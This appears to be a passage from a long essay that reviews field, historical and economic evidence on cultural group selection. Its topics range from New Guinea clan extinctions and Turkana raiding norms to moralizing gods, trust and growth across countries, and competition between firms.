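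A world of such clans might be less empty than it sounds. The clans would still have to solve new problems and build complicated machines, and their members might well be conscious if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. But nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious, and relying on it would be a big gamble.

The obvious remedy is to stop such clans from forming or growing. Doing this reliably might require the kind of surveillance Shulman's identical police could provide, and bring the risk of permanent tyranny he describes. In *Earth*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to Alexander's essay, Hanson raises another problem: a world government could decay like any other large system, and he thinks competition on the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure. The evidence for this has to come from smaller governments, which had rivals ready to replace them when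 they failed.

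## Field and historical tests of whether group competition spread cooperation

Cultural group selection is partly the historical claim that groups differ in their norms, that these differences affect which groups do well, and that the norms of successful groups spread because of that success. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this claim with records of clan warfare, village experiments and databases covering thousands of years. There is strong evidence that groups' norms differ, and fairly good evidence that norms affect success, at least in war. The evidence that success spreads norms is much weaker, because a norm can take centuries to spread and hardly anyone has recorded the norms of two competing groups before, during and after a contest.

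### How long groups take to replace one another

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated the speed of cultural group selection from anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea. Some of the best records concerned the Mae Enga, a highland people among whom, by one estimate, 35 percent of men died in war. About 18 percent of Mae Enga clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across all the peoples in the sample, the figure ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7. A clan that lost a war usually scattered, and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. Clans were rarely killed to the last person.

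Suppose one clan in ten has a norm that helps it win wars, clans with the norm never disappear, and 16.7 percent of the others disappear in each generation. Suppose also that the surviving clans start new clans on the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1.2 (1/0.833) per generation, so the norm would take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from one clan in ten to nine in ten. At the highest extinction rate in the sample it would take about 300 years, and at the lowest nearly 7,000.

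This is a best case, since clans also lose wars because they are small or unlucky. Soltis and colleagues likewise concluded that a single trait would take 500 years or more to spread through conflict between groups. That is fast enough to explain some of the changes since farming began, but much too slow to explain the changes in food sharing that anthropologists have seen among foragers within a single generation.

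In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the complexity scientist Turchin asks why New Guinea never developed large states, despite having some of the world's oldest farming and very frequent war. He argues that clans fight other clans of the same people, and he thinks clans are too small to matter much. Clans often disappear, but peoples hardly ever do, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. Mountains and thick forest make it hard for one people to conquer another. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, Iranian, Turkic and Mongol peoples each spread over thousands of kilometres.

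Some of his readers offered other explanations. One suggested that root crops are harder for a ruler to tax than stored grain. Another pointed out that war could be necessary for states to form without always producing them.

The essayist Gwern raises a more general objection in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Large cultures rarely die out, and when one does, most of its thousands of customs have little to do with its fall. Customs also keep changing as people follow fashions, adopt new technology and copy their neighbours. Selection that weak can barely remove bad customs as fast as new ones appear, so it can't build up many good ones. He compares this to running a business where the only feedback is whether you go bankrupt, so you never learn which of your many decisions was the mistake.

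Gwern's best evidence is the difference between traditional farming and traditional medicine. Farmers see results every year, and their methods work fairly well. Healers rarely get such clear feedback, and hardly any of their remedies work apart from simple treatments such as setting broken bones.

This is a strong argument against assuming that old customs contain hidden wisdom. It is weaker against cooperative norms, since Gwern accepts that selection could preserve a few widespread customs with large effects on survival, and a ban on stealing from one's own people might be one. But his point and Turchin's together pose a problem for the theory. Small groups disappear often but differ little from their neighbours, as the F_ST values for Kenyan clans showed, while large groups differ more but rarely disappear.

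Imitation and migration could also spread cooperation, and neither requires a group to die. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how people who shared underground water in California agreed on rules to protect it. Neighbouring districts later borrowed and adapted the rules. Supporters of group selection can cite this borrowing as evidence, while critics can cite the fact that the rules arose without competition between groups.

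Imitation doesn't always transfer behaviour, however. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from higher-status neighbours, yet they invest more in their daughters. Copying successful individuals can also make people less cooperative. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that players in laboratory games copied the highest earners, who tended to be the most selfish. Copying successful groups might spread cooperation better, but it is harder to study in a laboratory.

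### Whom people feel obliged to help

If competition between groups spread cooperative norms, those norms should favour members of the groups that competed. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples who compete for pasture and water in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about proper conduct, and used the answers to calculate F_ST between each pair of groups.

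Nearly all of these people also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Each participant judged stories about only one kind of stranger, who came from the main character's clan, a different clan in the same ethnic group, or a neighbouring ethnic group.

Participants approved of cooperation much less when the stranger came from a culturally distant group. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that someone would approve. Geographical distance had no significant effect once the analysis included F_ST. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation better than differences in other norms, which fits the idea that competition acts most strongly on norms that matter in war. Handley and Mathew acknowledge that they could not have predicted this result.

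Distance and cultural difference were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms, the best predictor, have the weakest link with distance. The way they assigned F_ST values is a bigger limitation. With one exception, everybody who judged a stranger from another people received the same F_ST value, an average over all six pairs of peoples. The main result therefore comes largely from comparing strangers from one's own people with strangers from any other. It shows that obligations weaken at that boundary, but hardly tests whether they weaken more for more culturally different peoples.

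The exception was a group of Rendille whose stories featured a Samburu stranger. Contrary to the prediction, the Rendille approved of helping Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although that clan was culturally closer. The Rendille are few and depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have agreed on this policy, which is close to how critics of group selection think norms arise.

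Handley and Mathew also argue that self-interest can't explain where cooperation stops. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause about half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace with other peoples. Yet Turkana norms discourage raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana and encourage raids on everyone else. If people adopted norms that benefited them, Handley and Mathew would expect the Turkana to have stopped raiding their neighbours too.

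This argument overlooks that the Turkana can punish a Turkana raider but not a Samburu one, so if they alone stopped raiding they would still lose cattle. Self-interest can therefore explain why norms stop where enforcement stops. It explains less well how a million people without formal leaders came to share and enforce the same rules. Handley and Mathew concede that their data can't show whether competition spread these norms directly, or whether it shaped human minds long ago and those minds then produced the norms.

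People's judgements about stories may also differ from their behaviour, as the Mukogodo example shows. Mathew and Boyd (2011) studied behaviour more directly in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, collecting accounts of 88 Turkana raids. Most raiding parties had several hundred men, who were mainly neither relatives nor everyday companions. In *Human Cooperation is a Complex Problem with Many Possible Solutions*, Richerson (2013) puts the risk of death at about 2 percent per raid, so a man who joined ten raids would have an 18 percent chance of being killed. No chief can order men to go. Some men desert, hang back or take more than their share of the animals, and their own communities beat or fine them.

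This is good evidence that people punish free riders outside laboratories and without a state, and the punishment probably helps the Turkana win. It is less clear why people punish. In experiments by Krasnow and colleagues (2012), people punished when it was likely to bring them more cooperation later, rather than whenever someone broke a norm. A Turkana man may have the same reason to punish a coward he expects to raid with again. Richerson himself notes that personal ties matter here, because the men who punish a cheat already know him.

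The study also can't show that groups without these norms lost, and that this is why the Turkana have them. The usual example of groups losing in this way comes from what is now South Sudan, where the Nuer were better organised for war than the neighbouring Dinka and expanded at their expense. The Nuer killed some Dinka, but many others joined them and became Nuer. These events follow the sequence in the theory, but they mainly show the value of skill at war, and one example can't show how often cooperation spread this way.

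### Differences within a single culture

Economists and anthropologists long compared cooperation across societies by running experiments in one or a few places in each, and they often attributed any differences to culture. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, Lamba and Mace (2011) objected that this method can't separate the effects of a society's culture from those of the particular village's circumstances.

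They visited 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Villagers decided how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters then increased and shared out equally. In another test, they divided up salt, which is valuable there. Behavior differed about as much between villages as it had between entire societies in earlier studies. Age and the size of a person's social network partly explained how much people gave in the game. Village size and the number of adult sisters living in the village partly explained what they did with the salt.

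These results weaken the claim that inherited norms explain why some groups cooperate more than others. People with the same language and customs may cooperate more or less depending on whom they live with. But Lamba and Mace explained only part of the variation, and small samples from each village would produce some differences by chance. The villages may also have developed their own norms. In that case, selection might act on villages, provided their norms lasted long enough for it to matter.

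Gomila's *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* examines two regions, in Ghana and Mexico, where many ethnic groups live side by side. If groups with better norms replace or absorb the rest, culture should become more uniform. The fieldwork didn't support this prediction, or the assumption that the cultural group is the unit that evolves. Gomila argues that the theory neglects the internal structure of groups. Supporters could reply that they expect selection only where groups compete, so a region where peoples coexist peacefully isn't a very demanding test.

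Comparisons of related peoples give mixed evidence on whether norms persist across generations. Mathew and Perreault (2015) studied the traditional behaviour of 172 Native American groups and found that cultural history explained more of it than the environment did. Critics say the study lumped all kinds of environment together instead of testing which conditions should favour which behaviour. For food sharing in nonindustrial societies, Ringen and colleagues (2019) found little sign that peoples with a common ancestry behave alike. Language and technology pass down the generations more reliably than rules about sharing food, so the case for stable norms is weakest for cooperative norms, which the theory most needs to explain.

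Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked at records from 60 societies and found that people nearly everywhere approve of helping relatives, helping the group, returning favours and being brave. Boyd and Richerson showed in theory that punishment can sustain any norm, so we might have expected societies to disagree widely about what is good. The finding fits the view that people choose norms that benefit them. It would also fit group selection if societies with the opposite norms died out before anyone could describe them, but researchers could test that only by finding out what those societies were like.

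### Cooperation after war

Researchers can also use wars as a test, by comparing people who experienced more violence with others in the same country who experienced less. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had been through more violence tended to take part in community life more, and often behaved more generously in experiments. In several studies, the effect lasted for years.

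These gains may not extend beyond the group. In experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone, people who had lived through war as children or young adults treated members of their own group more equally, but not outsiders. Bauer and colleagues describe this pattern as tentative across the studies as a whole, and warn that more cooperation within communities need not lead to peace between them.

Armed groups don't choose their victims at random. If they targeted community leaders, for example, the survivors might have been unusually cooperative before the war. The researchers checked for this where they could, and such targeting seems unlikely to explain similar results in so many countries.

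The results bear less directly on group selection than they might seem to. People became more cooperative within a few years, whether or not their side won, so selection between groups can't have produced the change. People seem instead to have been responding to danger, much as the tribal social instincts hypothesis would predict. The hypothesis would still need an explanation of where that response came from, and competition between groups is only one possibility.

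*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) combined models with an experiment in Papua New Guinea to examine whether competition between groups explains cooperation. In the models, group competition did not reliably produce cooperation on its own. Groups quickly became alike, which left little for selection to act on, and cooperative groups often ended up competing against each other. Repeated meetings between the same people didn't reliably produce cooperation either. Combining the two did, and favoured people who return generosity within their own group but are much less cooperative with outsiders. Participants in Papua New Guinea behaved this way.

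The experiment provides some of the best recent evidence that competition between groups helped to shape human cooperation, but also that competition alone wasn't enough. It can't rule out other histories that would have led to the same behaviour, and it offers little support for the hope that competition between groups makes people kinder to everyone.

### What drove the growth of states

Historical databases let researchers test the theory on a much larger scale. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, starting with small communities spread over a realistic map. Communities could acquire institutions that helped large societies hold together, but these were a burden to maintain and tended to disappear without war. Societies that had them won more wars and passed them on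 to the people they conquered. Mountains made conquest harder, and war grew more intense as military technology such as chariots and cavalry spread outward from the steppe.

The simulation explained 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared. Without the spread of military technology, it explained only 16 percent. In a more statistical study in 2020, Turchin and his co-authors reported that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. They found no support for the popular idea that large societies arose mainly where the land was naturally suited to productive farming.

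The model's success is impressive, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The simulation would produce the same map whether its "institutions" were a widely shared sense of duty or an efficient system of forced labour. Distance from the steppe is also only a rough measure of the amount of warfare. Steppe peoples traded with their neighbours as well as raiding them, and places near the steppe differed from distant ones in other ways.

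Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) dealt with some of these problems in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a database of features of past societies recorded century by century, to check which changes came first. They compared 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. In the best model, the main causes were more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. This doesn't contradict the 2020 finding, since farmers can raise yields on land that isn't naturally very productive.

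In general, the test supports theories that emphasise war over those in which states grew mainly by providing useful services to their people. It is weaker evidence about how institutions spread from one society to another. Turchin and the mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets concluded in a 2021 review of Seshat results that the most important large changes came from interactions between societies, including warfare, cultural exchange and selective imitation. Supporters of cultural group selection count all of these as part of it, though critics would attribute much of the imitation to self-interest.

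### The dispute over moralizing gods

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and others have argued that belief in gods who watch people and punish wrongdoing helped societies grow. Someone who thinks a god is watching may deal honestly with a stranger even when no human could catch him cheating. Groups with such beliefs would then have cooperated on a larger scale and displaced or converted groups without them.

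Purzycki and colleagues (2016) tested whether religious beliefs affect generosity to strangers, using 591 people in eight societies, from hunter-gatherers to city dwellers. Participants divided coins between distant people who shared their religion and either themselves or their local community. The more they thought their god knew about and punished people's behaviour, the more they tended to give to the distant strangers. This suggests that such beliefs can extend cooperation beyond a person's acquaintances to strangers of the same religion. It doesn't show that the beliefs spread because the groups that held them succeeded.

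Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Nature* that Norenzayan's theory had the order of events wrong. Using Seshat data on 414 societies, they reported that moralizing gods usually appeared after a society had grown to about a million people. Belief in these gods therefore couldn't have caused the growth, although it might have helped to hold large empires together afterwards.

Bret Beheim and colleagues, including Norenzayan, then checked the data. For 61 percent of the entries on moralizing gods, nobody knew whether people had believed in them, and Whitehouse and colleagues had counted these entries as evidence that the belief was absent. Most of the gaps were in smaller societies, which are less likely to have left written records, so this choice by itself could make the gods appear late. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known entries, or filled the gaps with standard methods,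 the result reversed and the gods came first. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021.

The reversed result doesn't establish Norenzayan's theory. Beheim and colleagues warned that the data had serious problems whichever way the analysis came out, and a society's earliest surviving evidence of a belief may date from centuries after the belief arose. The Seshat researchers revised their data and published new analyses starting in 2022. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues found that war between societies, supported by the resources to wage it, drove the growth of both large societies and moralizing religions. They found little evidence that either directly caused the other.

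If they are right, competition between groups helped spread religions that tell people to treat one another well, but those religions didn't make the groups large. Their conclusion depends on the same patchy records and on using military technology to measure how much societies fought, so it needs confirmation from people who didn't build the database.

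## Whether trust in strangers makes nations and regions richer

Groups compete through trade as well as war. Where people can do business with strangers without much fear of fraud, they should make more deals and spend less on protecting themselves. If cooperative norms give groups an advantage, nations and regions where people trust strangers ought to be richer than those where people trust only relatives and friends. Economists have been testing this since the 1990s. A positive result would support only part of the theory of cultural group selection, though, because a trusting region can grow rich without its norms spreading to anyone else.

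### Measuring trust

Most of the evidence comes from one survey question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or you have to be very careful with them. A country's level of trust is the percentage of respondents who choose the first answer. Roth (2024), in *Trust and Growth*, compiled figures for 75 countries between 1980 and 2015. The averages range from 3.5 percent in Trinidad and Tobago to 67.9 percent in Norway.

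The question is vague, because a villager may take "most people" to mean their neighbours, while someone in a big city thinks of strangers on a train. It also measures what people expect of others, while the cooperative norm is to be honest oneself, so a country of honest people who distrust others would get a low score.

Trust games measure behaviour instead. One player receives, say, 10 dollars and decides how much to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples that amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. If the first player sends everything and the stranger returns half of the 30 dollars, each ends up with 15. The amount returned is a fair measure of the stranger's honesty, but the amount sent is a less clear measure of the first player's trust, because a generous person or a gambler would also send a lot. In a lost-wallet experiment, researchers hand in wallets at places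 such as hotels and banks and count how many the staff return to their owners. This tests honesty without asking anyone about it, but the staff may only be following their employer's rules.

### Why trust might pay

A firm that expects its supplier to keep its word can sign a short contract and needn't send inspectors. Its managers can then spend more time on new products. Trust may also let firms grow, because an owner who trusts nobody outside her family has to make most decisions herself, which limits how much she can run. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) found that firms with headquarters in more trusting regions leave more decisions to their plant managers. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) found that European countries trade with and invest in each other less when their people trust each other less.

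Trust might also improve government. Ponzetto and Troiano, in *Social Capital, Government Expenditures and Growth*, report that countries and American states with more social capital (loosely, the norms and networks that help people cooperate, including trust) spend a larger share of output on public education. They think information spreads more widely in such places, so more voters understand the future benefits of education and reward politicians who pay for it.

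Cooperation inside a group can also make outsiders poorer. Members of a close-knit trade association, for example, may use their trust in one another to lobby for subsidies. In *Social Capital and Economic Growth in the Regions of Europe*, Muringani, Fitjar and Rodríguez-Pose therefore separate ties between groups from ties within a group. Ties between groups help knowledge spread, while ties within a group can make people short-sighted and attached to old ways of doing things. Parochial altruism might increase ties within groups and reduce ties between them.

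### Trust pays only where people are honest

In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016) model an investor who gives money to a partner, who either shares the proceeds as agreed or keeps everything. In an example with invented numbers, the investor has 100 dollars, investing S dollars with an honest partner brings her 20√S, and six partners in ten are honest. If she thinks only two in ten are honest, she invests 4 dollars and ends up with 120 on average. If she thinks they all are, she invests all 100 and also averages 120, because she loses everything four times in ten. If she judges correctly, she invests 36 and averages 136.

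If nine in ten partners were honest and she knew it, she would invest 81 and end up with 181. So most of the gain comes from other people's honesty, and trust helps her benefit from it. But each partner would still do better by keeping the money unless someone punished him, so honesty has the same free-rider problem as work on the unpaved lane.

Survey data from 32 countries, mostly in Europe, fit the model. On a scale from 0 to 10, incomes were highest among people whose trust was around 7. Compared with them, people at 0 earned 14 percent less, about the same loss as from not going to college, and people at 10 earned 7.3 percent less. Wealth may make people more trusting, which could explain why incomes rise with trust up to 7 but hardly why they fall after that. Butler and colleagues also found that more trusting people were cheated more often by banks, plumbers and sellers of second-hand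 goods. They estimate that in a country where the average answer was 5, income would be highest at 6.7, so most people seem to trust less than would maximize their income.

Unlike the virtue Darwin described, which harms its bearer and helps the tribe, somewhat more trust than average seems to benefit the person who has it, so it could spread within a group without competition between groups. Honesty is harder to explain this way, but it may go together with trust. In trust games run by Butler and colleagues, trustworthy people also expected others to be trustworthy.

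### Comparing countries

*Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) compared 29 market economies. Between 1980 and 1992, a country where trust was ten points higher grew about 0.8 percentage points faster per year than an otherwise similar one. Over thirty years, that difference would make the higher-trust country about a quarter richer than the other.

But wealth and good government may also produce trust. Knack and Keefer found more trust in countries with higher and more equal incomes, better-educated people and institutions that restrain rulers. *A meta-analysis of the effect of education on social capital* (Huang, Maassen van den Brink and Groot, 2009) confirmed that education is strongly associated with trust, and rich countries can afford more education. For eight of the 29 countries, the trust figure came from surveys in the early 1990s, at the end of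 the period of growth it was used to explain.

Economists often handle this problem with an instrument, which is something that affects trust but has no other connection with growth, so any growth associated with it must have come through trust. Knack and Keefer used ethnic and linguistic make-up and the number of law students. But a country's ethnic divisions could plausibly affect its growth in other ways.

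Later researchers repeated the analysis with more countries and different assumptions. One group found that Knack and Keefer's result was robust only in a limited sense, though it was more robust in a sample of 41 countries. Another group studied 63 countries in the 1990s and removed unusual cases, particularly China. Trust then had a statistically significant effect in only 10 percent of 1,140 regressions, and the average effect was half as large as in earlier work.

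Even a sample of 63 countries provides fewer than 63 independent cases. Denmark, Norway and Sweden all have high trust and high incomes, but they also share much of their history, religion and law. If one of these caused both the trust and the wealth, the three countries would be closer to one independent case than three.

Roth avoids part of this problem by following 75 countries from 1980 to 2019 and testing whether each grew faster after its own trust rose. This controls for any feature of a country that never changes, such as its climate. He finds that growth rises with trust up to a trust level of 44.4 percent and falls beyond it. By his estimates, a rise in trust from 20 to 30 percent would add about half a percentage point to growth, and a rise from 60 to 70 percent would reduce growth by about as much. He suggests that very trusting societies may become complacent or let interest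 groups accumulate.

The falling part of the curve depends on few countries, because only ten had average trust above 44.4 percent. Nearly all of them were already rich, and rich countries tend to grow more slowly for other reasons. Roth controls for income, but this is hard to do perfectly. He also had to estimate trust for years without surveys, and he left out 31 countries that were neither democracies nor market economies.

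The most discouraging result comes from *Social capital and economic growth* (Xue, Reed and van Aert, 2025), which combined 957 estimates from 83 studies. The average correlation between social capital and growth, after controlling for other factors, was 0.175. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which is often a sign that researchers and journals favor positive results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.028, which means that social capital explained less than 0.1% of the variation in growth left unexplained by the other factors. Results for trust were similar to those for other kinds of social capital.

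That average may hide real effects. The estimates differed far more than chance would explain, so trust may help a lot in some places and do harm in others. Xue and colleagues also excluded studies that fitted a curve like Roth's. And a study that controls for something trust improves, such as education, will miss part of the benefit of trust. Bjørnskov (2022), in *Social trust and patterns of growth*, reads the literature more favourably and thinks that some later papers have dealt with the problem of cause and effect. He cites two, one of which studies Americans descended from immigrants.

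### Trust inherited from emigrants

In *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Algan and Cahuc (2010) estimated how much people in 24 places trusted strangers in 1935, long before anyone surveyed them, and how that had changed by 2000. Children tend to resemble their parents in how much they trust strangers, so an American whose grandparents left Germany in 1900 may have inherited some of the trust that was normal in Germany then. Algan and Cahuc made their estimates by using American surveys to compare people whose families had arrived from these places at different times, allowing for age, education, income and religion.

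Germany's present wealth can't directly have made these people trusting, because they grew up in America. Comparing each country with its own past also removes the influence of geography and other things that stay the same.

The estimates suggest that trust can change a lot. Among people whose families emigrated early, those of French, British and German descent were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to trust strangers than those of Swedish descent. Among people whose families emigrated later, those of Swedish descent were more likely to trust strangers than those of French descent. Algan and Cahuc point out that Sweden was poor in the late nineteenth century and lost a record number of working days to labour disputes in the early 1900s, before its leaders reached a settlement that led to the welfare state.

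Differences in how much trust changed were associated with 45 percent of the differences in how much income changed. Algan and Cahuc estimate that if each country had inherited as much trust as Sweden, income per person in 2000 would have been 6 percent higher in the United Kingdom, 11 percent higher in France, 17 percent higher in Italy, 69 percent higher in Russia and 546 percent higher in Africa, which they treat as a single country. The African figure is hard to believe because it assumes that the relationship holds far outside the range of most of the data and that more than fifty countries share one level of trust.

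The samples are also small. Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012), commenting on the paper, don't dispute the link with growth but warn that most 1935 estimates come from tiny groups. Algan and Cahuc included any origin with more than 15 respondents. If 40 percent of 15 people say they trust others, even the narrowest commonly used margin of error is about 13 points either way, several times the gap between the French and the Swedes.

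People also choose which ancestry to report. Someone with a Swedish grandmother and an Italian grandfather might feel more Swedish because she is trusting, or because Swedes are known for being trusting. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) argue that such choices matter for all studies of this type in *Migration and the epidemiological approach*.

### Regions with different histories

Comparing regions within a country rules out differences in national law as an explanation. Tabellini (2010), in *Culture and institutions*, measured culture in European regions by trust, respect for others and a belief that people control their own lives. He used literacy at the end of the nineteenth century and how the region had been governed over the previous centuries as instruments for culture. The part of culture that these explained was strongly associated with present prosperity, even after he controlled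 for present education and urbanization around 1850.

The objection is that literacy might have made a region richer without changing its culture, for example by attracting industries that are still there. *Does Culture Cause Economic Development?* (2012) concludes that literacy is not a valid instrument and that past government predicts culture too weakly to be informative on its own. If so, Tabellini's data are consistent with culture causing prosperity but can't establish it.

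*Long-Term Persistence* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2016) studies towns in northern and central Italy, some of which governed themselves in the Middle Ages. Citizens of these free cities swore to help one another, and some of their pacts threatened to exclude anyone who broke them from trade. Today the former free cities have about two more non-profit organisations per thousand people than similar towns, where the average is about six. They are also more likely to have an organ-donation group, and their schoolchildren cheat less in national mathematics tests. In 1176 a league of free cities defeated the Holy Roman Emperor. Its members now score higher on these measures than free cities that stayed neutral, which score higher than those that sided with the emperor.

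A town might have become free because it was already unusual, so Guiso and colleagues looked at towns that had a bishop before the year 1000, which made self-government easier to organise. In the north, these towns are more civic today than towns that had no bishop then. In the south, where Norman kings prevented free cities from forming, having had a bishop makes no difference. Guiso and colleagues accept that this test doesn't completely rule out geography as an explanation.

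Spatial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring places to be alike, is also a problem for studies like these. If Tuscany had many free cities and is also civic for some unrelated reason, each Tuscan town would seem to support the theory, although they would all reflect the same coincidence. The Italian result also holds in comparisons between towns in the same area, which makes this explanation less likely.

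Even if the medieval experience made these towns more civic, it may not have made them richer. Guiso and colleagues measured civic life and used income only as a control. Knack and Keefer found that membership in formal groups was not related to trust or economic performance, so a town with many non-profits may have no economic advantage.

### Whether trust spreads to other groups

Even if trust raises incomes by the modest amounts estimated for Western Europe, cultural group selection would also require trusting countries to grow in population, attract imitators, or take in newcomers who adopt their norms.

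A richer country doesn't necessarily gain people. Rich societies now have few children, as Hanson complains, so prosperity no longer gives a culture more descendants the way it might have for farmers. Trusting countries today don't usually take over their neighbours either.

The evidence for imitation is also weak. In Roth's data, trust rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across the 75 countries. The six countries with the highest average trust (Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and New Zealand) all became more trusting, while trust fell in ten of the 13 Latin American countries. If the less trusting countries were copying the successful ones, the gap between them should have narrowed.

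A country's own economic growth does not reliably make its people more trusting either. Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Chile and India all had periods of rapid growth during these decades, but trust rose by about 15 points in the first two and fell by 4 in South Korea, 7 in Chile and 16 in India.

Trust can also change much faster than selection between countries could work. In the early 1980s, about half of Danes and half of Greeks said that most people can be trusted. By 2015 the figures were 74 percent and 10 percent. If we treat the two countries as equal in size, F_ST for this answer rose from almost zero to 0.42 in about thirty years. That is far above the figures for neighbouring countries given earlier, and Denmark's rise did not come from outcompeting other countries. If events inside a country can change trust by 40 points in a generation, selection between countries, which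 takes centuries, has little chance to act on it. However, the survey answers may reflect people's opinion of current conditions, while their norms of honesty change more slowly.

The Italian towns suggest that civic norms can last. If medieval self-government did create the difference between them, that difference has survived for more than 500 years even though the towns trade, intermarry and share a language. This is good evidence for the theory's claim that groups can stay different, but it gives little support to the idea that neighbours copy a norm that works. Harmful attitudes can last as long. Parts of Africa that lost many people to the slave trade are less trusting today, and German towns that were hostile to Jews in 1350 tended to be hostile to them in the 1920s.

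Domestic events seem to explain at least some of the changes. The Swedish settlement was a bargain between people who were tired of fighting each other, as critics of group selection would expect. Competition between firms may also change how people treat strangers, but that is selection among firms, which doesn't require one nation to displace another.

Migration might be the most promising route, since people do move to rich, trusting countries. The theory predicts that newcomers will adopt local norms quickly. Yet Algan and Cahuc found that trust in the country of origin still predicted the answers of Americans whose families had been in the United States for four generations. It accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between descent groups, so their families may have adopted much of the American attitude. But if full adoption takes several generations, immigration will increase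 a trusting country's population faster than it increases the number of residents who trust strangers.

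## Whether markets select ethical firms or merely effective ones

Nations almost never disappear, but roughly half of new American businesses close within five years, a far faster turnover than that of New Guinea's clans. Competition between firms therefore has far more chances to select among norms than competition between peoples or countries. Firms are also the closest human counterpart to Hanson's emulation firms, so it matters what kind of conduct competition between them has rewarded.

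Employees face the free-rider problem every day. A nurse who stays late to brief the next shift helps the hospital but gets little of the benefit, and no contract can list every such act. A firm whose staff do these things anyway should outcompete one whose staff don't, but its advantage over a rival that cheats its customers is less clear.

### Competition and workers' trust

Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, looked for evidence that competition between firms makes workers more cooperative. If rivalry between groups sustains cooperative norms, those norms should be stronger where firms compete harder. They measured these norms with the survey question on whether most people can be trusted, since people who trust others tend to be trustworthy too.

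One study began with a 2004 survey of 614 American workers, and counted an industry as competitive if its 50 largest firms had a small share of its sales. By this measure, selling used cars is very competitive and making chocolate from cacao beans is hardly competitive. Workers were 1.9 percentage points more likely to trust people where the big firms' share was ten points smaller, after allowing for income, education and other traits. People early in their working lives were no more trusting in competitive industries than elsewhere, and the difference grew with age and likely experience, which suggests that trusting people weren't simply choosing those industries.

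The second test used changes in state banking laws. In the 1970s, American states began to let banks open branches more freely and operate across state lines. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and more closed. Because the states acted in different years, Francois and colleagues could check whether trust changed when each state's law did, using 17,455 survey answers from 41 states between 1973 and 1994. They found no sign that trust was rising before a reform. It stayed flat for about three years afterwards and then began to rise.

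The size of the effect is uncertain. A draft of the paper estimates that trust rose by 1.6 points a year after a state admitted outside banks, while its supplement gives just over 1 point. In ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), Joseph Henrich describes a rise of more than 12 points in about a decade. That is a large rise to attribute to a banking reform, and Americans overall became less trusting over the same years. Easier credit might also have made people more trusting for reasons unrelated to their workplaces. Francois and colleagues accept that state-level data can't separate these explanations.

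They therefore turned to a German survey that put the trust question to the same people in 2003, 2008 and 2013. Here they measured competition by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and almost 0 for an industry of many tiny firms. Three equal firms give 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, and four give 0.25. Workers who moved from an industry that scored 0.33 to one that scored 0.25 became about 4 percentage points more likely to trust people (0.45 × 0.083). Those who moved to a less competitive industry became less trusting, and those who stayed in their industry hardly changed.

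People who were already becoming more trusting were no more likely to move into competitive industries, and those who moved didn't earn more there. Still, only about a quarter of the observations involved a change of industry. About 27 percent of people switched between trusting and not trusting from one survey to the next, so the measure is noisy.

The last test was a laboratory game in Paris. Two players received 10 euros each and could put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. A player got back 0.75 euros for every euro she gave, so, as on the unpaved lane, she did best by giving nothing. Players changed partners after each of the 19 rounds. The median contribution started at around 2 euros and fell to well below 1 euro.

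Other players faced the same game, except that a pair received its pot only if it had put in at least as much as a rival pair. If everyone gives 10 euros, each player ends up with 15. If one player gives 9 instead, her pair falls short and she ends up with only the euro she kept. If she gives nothing, she ends up with 10. Giving everything is therefore in her interest as long as everyone else does, but giving nothing is also stable if nobody gives. Median contributions in this version started just below 5 euros, soon passed 6 and stayed above it until the final round. Afterwards, 67 percent of these players said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent of the others.

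Players who happened to meet generous partners became more trusting, and so did players who met generous rivals, even though a generous rival made them poorer. They seem to have been learning what strangers are like, rather than just feeling pleased with their winnings.

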